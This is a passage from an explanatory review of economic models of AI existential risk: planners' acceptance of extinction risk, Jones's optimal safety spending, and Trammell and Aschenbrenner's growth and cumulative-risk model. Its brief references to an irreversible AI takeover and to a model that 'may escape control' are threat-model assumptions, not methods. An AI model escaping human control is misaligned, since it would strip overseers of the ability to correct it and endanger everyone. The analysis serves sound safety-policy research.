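Their advice to refuse almost any risky AI thus depends on this calibration. With γ = 1.5 and Jones's value of life, the planner would accept certain extinction 63 years away instead of 196. It would also accept a mounting hazard with ε up to about 0.0003, roughly 70 times the earlier limit. Their case for spending on safety depends much less on the calibration. To remove a 10% immediate risk, a planner with Jones's value of life would still pay 80% of consumption if γ = 1 and around 90% if γ is 1.5 or 2.

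### Longer lives and the choice of planner

Jones's planner accepts much more risk when AI also halves the ordinary death rate. Growiec and Prettner treat this benefit as equivalent to a reduction in other extinction risks, such as asteroids and pandemics. They argue that those risks are too small for reducing them to matter, since humanity would probably survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers.

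The two cases have the same algebra but very different numbers. In Jones's model about 1% of people die each year, which is far above any plausible yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. If one of the three percentage points in Growiec and Prettner's discount rate represents ordinary mortality, and AI halves that mortality, the immediate cutoff with γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 17%.

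Growiec and Prettner call for "due caution" with their results because γ determines both how willing people are to have unequal consumption at different dates, which affects saving, and how willing humanity is to gamble with its existence. There is no obvious reason why the two should be linked. Epstein-Zin-Weil utility functions, which are more general, separate them, but Growiec and Prettner leave that for future research.

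They also doubt that a planner should treat extinction like an individual's risk of death. A person who dies may leave children, but nobody survives an extinction, so humanity may have good reason to be more careful than individuals are. They suggest that giving extinction risk extra weight would act like raising the discount rate, and they already test several higher rates. But a higher rate can make the planner less careful. At ρ = 5%, the planner accepts certain extinction if it is 118 years away, instead of 196. Their adjustment describes people who overestimate the chance of extinction. To describe people who consider extinction worse, the model would have to assign it a lower utility.

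*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. This can happen because a population that will probably die out soon anyway has less future to protect. For example, with a constant hazard and a 3% discount rate, cutting the yearly hazard from 1% to zero raises the value of the future from 25 to 33 years of today's utility, while cutting it from 5% to 4% raises the value only from 12.5 to 14.3 years.

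### The paper's reception

By Growiec's account, audiences at conferences and seminars liked the paper, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to reviewers. Another journal sent it out for review and then rejected it too. One reviewer complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and lacked empirical support, and the reviews also described the assumption of an irreversible takeover as too absolute.

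Growiec replied that nobody can estimate the probability of doom from past cases, because humanity has never lost control to a superhuman AI. He added that the main argument doesn't depend on any particular probability. This is a fair answer, since readers can compare the cutoffs with whatever probability they believe. An objection to the value of life on which the cutoffs depend would have been harder to answer.

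He thinks that economics journals favour empirical work, which in this field is out of date almost as soon as researchers collect the data, and that the subject of extinction frightens editors. A journal eventually published the paper. Growiec lists it on his web page *AI Doom* as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*.

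## Jones's model of how much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks what share of GDP they should spend on making it less dangerous. In his model, the remaining risk depends on how much they spend, whereas Growiec and Prettner calculate what a planner would pay to remove a risk completely. Jones finds that people should spend at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tries, even if they care only about those already alive.

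### Two rough calculations

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people went out less and businesses closed, which cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. Jones treats this lost output as spending to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Spending a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk from AI might therefore be worthwhile.

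Jones doesn't rely heavily on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that losing 4% of output was the right amount. His earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a Covid mortality rate of 0.44%. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the lost output prevented. About 1.3 million Americans died despite that loss, so the 0.3% figure is closer to the share of people who died than to the reduction in risk that the 4% achieved.

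His second calculation uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years, at around 5% of GDP a year. But they should pay that much only if it removes the whole risk.

### Dividing income between consumption and safety

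In the model, people face a single period of danger that lasts T years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. During the period, each person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x, so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV, subject to c + x = y

Here δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as people spend more on safety. V is the utility that survivors can expect over the rest of their lives, and β is the discount factor that converts V into today's terms.

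Another dollar for safety reduces consumption, which costs u′(c). It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and each unit of that probability is worth βV. People should keep spending until the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

This is the model's first-order condition. If s is the share of income that people spend on safety, it can also take the form

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × L

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and L is the discounted value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones divides $10 million by consumption per person of $56,000 and gets about 180. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. He regards these inputs as cautious, but they are not measurements. In slides from July 2025, Jones used an η ten times higher and a risk ten times lower, which gives the same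 1.8%.

For the full calculation, he assumes that the risk falls along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

Without any spending on safety, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The parameter k measures how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets k using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety, which gives k = −T ln(1 − ξ). If ξ is 0.5, the first year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk and the second removes half of what is left, so returns diminish.

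The best choice may be to spend nothing. With y set to 1, the first dollar lowers the risk at a rate of kφδ₀, so people should spend nothing if

kφδ₀L ≤ 1

Jones's March 2025 version, whose figures he kept in his August slides, uses these values:

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
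| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Length of the dangerous period, T | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Risk aversion, γ | 2 | fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value of future generations | 0 | 0 |

### The optimal share of GDP

A 40-year-old with 40 years to live has 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the 180 by a quarter. Discounting over ten years brings L down to about 122. The test for spending nothing is then 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.2, well above 1. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety each year for the decade, which would lower the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%.

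| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
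| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future generations count as one extra population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The optimal share can be lower when spending is more effective, as in the 12.5% case, because people get most of the available safety with less spending. Risk aversion has little effect on how much to spend, although it was the main factor in whether to accept AI at all. With the value of life held fixed, lowering risk aversion (γ) from 2 to 1 raises the optimal share only from 15.8% to about 18%, and γ has no effect on whether the first dollar is worthwhile.

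In the last row, Jones assumes that there will be as many future people as there are people alive today, and that each has twice as much life to lose as a 40-year-old. Counting them roughly triples the value of survival and almost doubles the optimal share. This is a very modest allowance for the future, given how many people might live if humanity survives.

To account for uncertainty, Jones solves the model 10 million times, each time drawing the first five parameters at random from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely. He then repeats this with the allowance for future generations, and again with an initial risk of up to 10%.

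| Simulation | Average optimal share | Draws in which zero is best | Draws with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One extra population of future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones bases his statement that spending 1% of GDP is justified in most cases on the 65.1% figure. He chose the ranges himself and has no data on how likely each value is, so the figure is not a 65% probability that such spending is right. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

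### Counting ten years of costs

Jones's equations leave out most of the cost of safety spending. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. The curve for δ(x) includes the safety bought by all ten years of spending, but the utility term subtracts only one year's spending, or 0.158 of a year's consumption. His rough calculation avoids this mistake because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years over which people pay.

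In his August 2025 slides, Jones describes a baseline in which spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost about $85,000 a person. Early dollars buy more safety than later ones, but even the first dollar brings a benefit of only about 42 cents, so on these assumptions society should spend nothing.

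The correction is to multiply the cost by the length of the period:

T × u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

When T is 10, this has the same effect on the optimal share as making the initial risk ten times smaller. With the other baseline values unchanged, the results are:

| Initial extinction risk | Optimal share in Jones's equation | Optimal share with all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
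| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The initial risk now has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. Someone who accepts the survey's median of 5% or 10% would still spend enormous sums, although the researchers' estimates were not limited to the next ten years. If future generations are taken into account as Jones does, spending about 5% of GDP would be justified even at a risk of 1%.

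In the simulation, by a rough calculation, spending nothing also becomes the best choice in more than four-fifths of the draws with the baseline ranges, and in about half when the risk can be as high as 10%. The simple formula that gave 1.8% has the same problem. If the period lasts 20 years, a life is worth 9 periods of consumption rather than 180, and the answer falls to 0.09% of GDP a year. For the United States, that is still around $28 billion a year.

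### How much risk money can remove

Whether 1% of GDP is too much to spend depends mostly on how far it would lower the risk of extinction. Spending that much for ten years would cost each person about $8,500. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline curve, it lowers the risk by only 0.034 points.

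But there is little reason to trust the curve at such low levels of spending. It implies that the trillionth dollar is 98% as effective as the first. Real programmes would presumably fund the most promising projects first, so their returns would fall much faster. Suppose that spending 0.1% of GDP a year, or about $31 billion in the United States, could cut a 1% risk to 0.9%. Each person would pay $850 over the decade for a benefit worth $10,000. The case for spending far more than today would then be very strong, even if the case for spending 15.8% of GDP remained weak.

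In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an October talk to the Public Affairs Council, Jones (2025) suggested spending $100 billion on safety, a third of 1% of US GDP, and called it easy to justify. He acknowledged that his rough calculation left out how effective the spending would be. Spending that amount every year for ten years would cost about $2,900 a person, and to be worth it, would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. It seems reasonable to hope that a trillion dollars would do that, but Jones's July slides list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question.

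Spending on safety could even increase the risk, whereas in Jones's simulation it has no effect at worst. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), observes that many people who try to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of increasing it.

### What society spends now

Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Neither gives a figure for current spending, which Jones's July slides list as an open question.

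The $50 million estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite is for 2020, and the field has grown since then. Still, Jones's 1%, or $310 billion, is about 6,000 times as much. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it would be less than a sixtieth of Jones's figure. The title of Impatient_Longtermist's post refers to a shortfall by a factor of more than 1,000. Measured against the post's lower target of $290 billion, that would put current spending below $290 million a year. However, Impatient_Longtermist wrote the post with the help of AI, and it is weak evidence for any particular total.

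A better count would also need a rule for what to include, because training a chatbot to follow instructions may make it safer, more profitable or both. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a response to Jones, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts total investment in AI at only about 1% of US GDP in 2025. Safety spending would therefore probably be well below 1% of GDP, even under a generous definition. Lashkari also puts US spending on limiting and preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP, which is a precedent for spending around 1% of GDP against a long-term danger.

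### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Like Jones, Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that concern for people alive today is enough to justify much more spending, though they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war.

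If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in the century is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people gives each person at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

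Shulman and Thornley then consider things a government could buy, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. They argue that many of these pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. An important advantage of this approach is that a government considering a vaccine programme has to estimate only its cost and how much it would reduce the risk, whereas Jones needs a curve relating spending to risk reduction from the first dollar to several years of GDP. But the approach is easier to apply to pandemics than to AI, where people know much less about which measures would work.

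Their AI estimate is also the most speculative of the three, as they acknowledge. It accounts for more than half of the 1% total, so if the AI risk is negligible, the total falls to about 0.5%, which is still several times the risk from cars.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. If the loss of all future people matters overwhelmingly in moral terms, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for a tiny reduction in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. Cost-benefit analysis would justify much smaller sacrifices, and governments already use it for roads and medicines. Shulman and Thornley believe it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy designed for the distant future. They would fund further measures, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, only as far as voters are willing to pay for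 them.

### Whether safety work could absorb the money

If each safety researcher cost $1 million a year, including computers, $310 billion would employ 310,000 of them. No such workforce exists, and a sudden rush of money might mainly raise salaries or pay for poor research. A society would have to build up to this level of spending, which is hard if the danger is only five or ten years away. Jones's model has no such delay, because it assumes a dollar spent in the first year is as effective as one spent in the last.

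But x can be any consumption that people give up for safety, not just a research budget, in the same way that most of the Covid "spending" was output that nobody produced. In *I think we will be ok*, written after the conference where Jones presented the paper, Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. Slowing down doesn't require hundreds of thousands of new researchers. But Gans expects no slowdown, because AI is too valuable economically.

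In Jones's model, income stays the same whatever people do about safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, so spending on safety is difficult to separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI. If a measure delayed useful AI by a year, its full cost would be its budget plus the benefits lost that year. But safety research that made AI more reliable could recover part of its cost.

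Lashkari also questions using a single probability when experts disagree widely. A planner could instead judge each policy by the worst plausible probability, which would generally favour more spending. But the planner would still be unsure how effective the spending would be, and might spend nothing if equally pessimistic about that.

### A global benefit and a national bill

Most of the people protected by American safety spending would live in other countries. Chevalier, an economist who commented on the paper at the conference, notes that Jones doesn't specify who would pay. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she interprets the model as having every government contribute in proportion to its country's GDP. If only one country pays, each 1% of its GDP removes less risk than if every country contributed 1%. For example, if ξ describes the effect of spending a year of the whole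 world's GDP and the country produces a quarter of that GDP, each 1% removes only about a quarter as much risk.

Asteroid defence is a closer comparison than Covid, since an asteroid could kill everyone and no country can keep the benefit of deflecting one to itself. During Covid, people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected others, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier estimates that US asteroid defence efforts since 2015 have lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population over ten years by about 12 in a million. Her generous estimate of the cost is $3 billion. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million for each life saved on average, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the years a person would have left after the dangerous decade.

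The calculation involves a good deal of guesswork, such as the assumption that asteroid defence has permanently halved the risk. The low figure also doesn't prove that Americans care little about extinction. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9% of adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. People may want protection but be unable to judge whether the government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. Judging this would be even harder with AI, because experts' estimates of its risk are largely subjective, whereas astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

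The main difficulty is persuading other countries to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and most other countries spend almost nothing. They could rely on American AI safety research in the same way. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted AI development instead, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might speed up their own, which would cancel some of the reduction in risk.

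## Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth, safety and cumulative risk

In Jones's model of safety spending, people have a fixed income and face a single period of danger. Over a longer span, growth brings new dangers through new technology, but it also raises incomes, which makes people willing to pay more for protection. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model that includes both effects. They conclude that if people regulate technology well, faster progress usually improves humanity's chance of lasting survival, even when it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

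### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument builds on Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), which studies an economy in which some technologies, such as vaccines, save lives and others threaten them. With a standard utility function, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, as it does in Jones's later work on AI. A society that gets richer therefore shifts effort from raising consumption to protecting life, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls a "pivot to safety". The best growth rate can be far below the highest feasible one, and in some cases it is zero.

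As evidence, Jones cites health spending in a summary of his research, also called *Life and Growth*. Its share of GDP is rising in every OECD country with data. But people who buy health care mainly protect themselves, whereas countries can leave protection from extinction to others, as most do with asteroid defence. Rising health budgets therefore don't show that societies will spend enough on preventing extinction.

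Aschenbrenner applied the idea to extinction in drafts from 2019 and 2020. In his economy, people produce consumption goods C and safety goods H, and the extinction hazard is

δ = δ̄ C^ε / H^β

A 1% rise in C raises the hazard by ε%, and a 1% rise in H lowers it by β%. If ε is larger than β, doubling both kinds of output raises the hazard, so people have to shift work towards safety to lower it. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds strongly to the danger and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

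According to a summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, a society could limit its consumption and still be in danger. The later version, written with Trammell, makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology.

### Two exponents

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, measure technology, A, by the most that people could consume if they took no precautions. People actually consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products:

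C = Ax

(In Jones's spending model, x was the amount spent on safety. Here it is the share that people keep.) Technology grows at a constant rate g, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the general level of danger. If precautions stay the same, a 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard by α%. A 1% cut in x lowers it by β%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology adds to the danger unless people respond. They also assume that β is greater than 1, which gives safety diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up half of potential consumption removes 75% of the hazard, while giving up another quarter removes only a further 19% of the original hazard.

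Their third assumption, that β is greater than α, matters most. Since x is C/A, the hazard can also be written as

δ = δ̄ C^β / A^(β−α)

If technology doubles while people keep their consumption constant and put all the extra output into safety, the hazard halves when α = 1 and β = 2. If α were 3 instead, the hazard would double, and people could make themselves safe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero.

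### The existential risk Kuznets curve

A planner who chooses x weighs a little more consumption now against a little more danger. Raising consumption by 1% adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β%, which costs βδV, where V is the expected discounted value of humanity's future. Once the planner is taking precautions, the two are equal:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV)

In a poor society, consumption is so valuable that the planner takes no precautions, and the hazard rises by αg a year. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, and at some point the planner starts to cut x and the hazard begins to fall. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the environmental version, pollution worsens as a country industrialises and improves once its people can afford clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs the "existential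 risk Kuznets curve".

Humanity can survive for ever only if the hazard falls fast enough for the sum of all future hazards to be finite, and that depends on γ. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V approaches a ceiling too, and the hazard falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). With γ = 1.5, it halves every time consumption quadruples. In the long run it falls each year by

g × (β−α)(γ−1) / (β+γ−1)

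which is fast enough. With γ = 1, the future keeps becoming more valuable, but the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since the start. If it equals 1/t, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of lasting from year 1,000 to year 10,000, another one-in-ten chance of reaching year 100,000, and so on, so extinction is eventually certain. With γ below 1, the hazard never falls below a fixed level. The ceiling on utility that made Jones's planner wary of AI is therefore also what makes permanent survival possible in this model. (Surviving "for ever" means avoiding man-made catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural ones, whose probability they put below 1 in 870,000 a year.)

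They illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and a discount rate and growth rate of 2%. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. They value a year of life at 4 years of consumption, close to Jones's 6 and far below Growiec and Prettner's 430. With these values, the hazard rises to about 0.18% a year in roughly 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

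The hazard declines so slowly that it doesn't return to today's level until about a century after the peak, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. The planner gives up no consumption for safety in the first 25 years, but 125 years from now gives up around 70% of potential consumption, compared with 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the long period without any precautions is unappealing. It disappears if they assume that the first small precautions are extremely effective, which doesn't affect the hazard in the long run.

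### Why speed can reduce the total risk

Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, we can add it up over technology levels instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves. Humanity has to pass through every level, and doubling the speed halves the time it spends at each.

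Suppose technology must pass through three more stages before it makes the world completely safe. The hazard is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third. Each stage takes 50 years at normal speed and 25 years at double speed.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction in the first 50 years | 5% | 24% |
| Risk of extinction over all three stages | 45% | 26% |

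For people living through the first 50 years, faster progress would multiply the danger almost fivefold, because it brings the second stage forward. But it would also greatly improve humanity's chance of reaching safety. If progress stopped in the first stage, the hazard would stay at 0.1% a year forever. Humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years, but extinction would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

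A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument fails if the peak hazard is high enough. Suppose the hazard in the second stage is 10% a year. The chance of reaching safety is then 8% at double speed and less than 1% at normal speed, so moving faster is still better than moving slowly. But stopping before the peak may be better than either. At a discount rate of 2%, 1,000 expected years at the first stage are worth 48 years of today's utility, compared with 50 if there were no danger. Only someone who cared mainly about the very distant future would give that up for an 8% chance of permanent safety. In their 2025 conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

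Precautions strengthen the case for faster growth when the planner chooses them well. People who expect to be richer have more to lose, so they take more precautions now. In the simulation, permanently doubling the growth rate would raise the chance of survival from 65% to at least 80%, while a one-time gain of ten years of progress would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

### When the advance itself is dangerous

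The analysis so far concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls state risk, the danger that accrues for each year spent at a level of technology. He distinguishes it from transition risk, which accrues with each advance, as when a laboratory trains an AI whose properties nobody yet knows. In the "Russian roulette" model in Jones's *Life and Growth*, every discovery carries some chance of catastrophe. Faster research produces more discoveries each year, but the total number needed to reach a given level of technology is the same. Only stopping research reduces the total, and Jones's planner eventually stops when γ is above 1.

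To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

The exponent ζ determines how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of technological progress. With fixed precautions and ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time needed for a given advance. Cumulative risk stays the same, just as the total risk from a given number of trigger pulls in Russian roulette doesn't depend on how quickly they happen. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so cumulative risk doubles. This could happen if laboratories that run many dangerous experiments at once have less chance to learn from each one.

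If both kinds of risk exist, there may be a safest speed. In a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this speed can be finite when ζ is above 1, but remains positive as long as there is any state risk. They add in that version's abstract that it "may easily be high".

How high it is depends heavily on ζ. Suppose precautions never change and technology has to improve tenfold before it is safe. State risk is 0.1% a year until then, and transition risk adds another 0.1% a year when technology grows at 2%.

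| Growth of technology | Years to safety | Chance of survival, ζ = 1 | Chance of survival, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 461 | 56% | 61% |
| 2% | 115 | 79% | 79% |
| 10% | 23 | 87% | 55% |
| 30% | 8 | 88% | 18% |

With ζ = 1, faster growth is always safer, although growth above 10% adds little safety. With ζ = 2, the safest growth rate is 2%, and the explosive growth that some economists expect from AI would probably be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ.

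They do show that good policy can make speed safe at much higher values of ζ. Once the planner is taking precautions, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1)

which is 5 for the values of β and γ in their simulation. With ζ = 2, for example, the planner would respond to a doubling of speed by cutting consumption by 43%. The yearly hazard would rise by about a third instead of quadrupling, and since it would last half as long, cumulative risk would fall by about a third.

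This is a lot to ask of a society, and the result has two further limits. The threshold for ζ is 1 instead of 5 until the planner starts taking precautions, and in the simulation the planner doesn't start for another 25 years. The formula also assumes that one safety effort covers every experiment under way, which is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect new diseases but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

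*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that AI poses both state risk and transition risk. A model in use may escape control in any month, which is a state risk, while training a more capable model brings a transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the step hazard unchanged, but it also gives safety researchers more time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function leaves out this benefit because its precautions depend on how much people sacrifice, not on how long they have been learning.

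### If policy lags behind technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls over time as 1/(1+t)², whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1+t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1−k) for any k below 1. When technology stands still (k = 0), humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for ever. With k = 0.5 the chance is 14%, and with k = 1 or more it is zero. Faster technology raises the risk here because precautions improve on a fixed timetable and don't speed up with it.

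A more realistic possibility is that governments respond well, but late. Suppose that society takes no precautions until a certain number of years from now, and from then on does exactly what the planner would do. With the other numbers from the simulation, and state risk only, the chances of survival are roughly as follows:

| Growth of technology | No delay | Precautions start in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
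|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 78% |
| 30% | 97% | 92% | 23% | 0% |

At 2% growth, a 30-year delay in taking precautions does almost no harm, since the planner would have waited 25 years anyway. At 30% growth, the planner would start within two years and would be giving up about 70% of potential consumption after about eight years. Few governments have changed their spending that quickly outside a war. Fast progress is safer than slow progress if precautions begin within about 16 years, but far more dangerous if they begin later.

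Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond to worries about bad policy by arguing that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich and cautious sooner. This is convincing at ordinary growth rates, but at the rates transformative AI might bring, a failure that is short by historical standards could still last long enough. In the extreme case, precautions never start, as with Growiec and Prettner's AI, which ignores the dangers of growth.

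There are reasons to expect a long delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this greatly understates the sacrifice because it leaves out what people forgo through regulation. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's view that current policy is far from optimal even for a government that discounts the future normally. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman had already argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear falling behind their rivals, and that low consumption isn't the main reason people take such risks. On his account, countries may go on building these weapons however rich they become. If he is right, growth alone doesn't start the pivot to safety, and agreements between rivals matter more than income.

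Companies may not shift towards safety either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI developer divides its computing power and finds that growth need not shift the balance from serving customers towards safety research. One reason is that each extra unit of service is worth the same in this model, however much the developer already provides, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Constant value is a better assumption for a company than for a society, since a company usually still values an extra dollar as much after its revenue doubles. If companies don't shift, the pressure for safety would have to come from voters and governments.

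### If danger outruns safety

Even perfect policy can't help much if technology adds to the danger almost as fast as people can remove it. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, and the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year. If α were 1.9, the hazard would fall by only 0.04% a year. If it fell that slowly from the same peak of 0.18%, humanity would have only a few percent chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make their graph clear, and no measurement shows that β exceeds α for AI.

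Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that if β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption collapses, so the speed of growth does not affect whether it happens. But growth can greatly affect when it happens. A society that stopped growing and stayed at today's hazard of 0.1% a year could expect to last another 1,000 years, while one that kept growing might have far fewer. They note that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy when γ is below 1 and extinction is certain either way.

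### What to speed up and what to regulate

The 2024 paper's result applies when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together, so it is too narrow to support the conclusion in Faster, Please!'s newsletter article *AI acceleration* that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research. Similarly, work on controlling AI could speed up while work on making it more powerful slowed down.

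They also insist that the paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They would support measures to reduce risk today that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. Whether limits on the most capable AI systems would meet these conditions depends on how much other research comes to rely on those systems. If AI does most of the world's research, restricting it would be hard to distinguish from the broad slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against.

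## Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adopting slowly while learning

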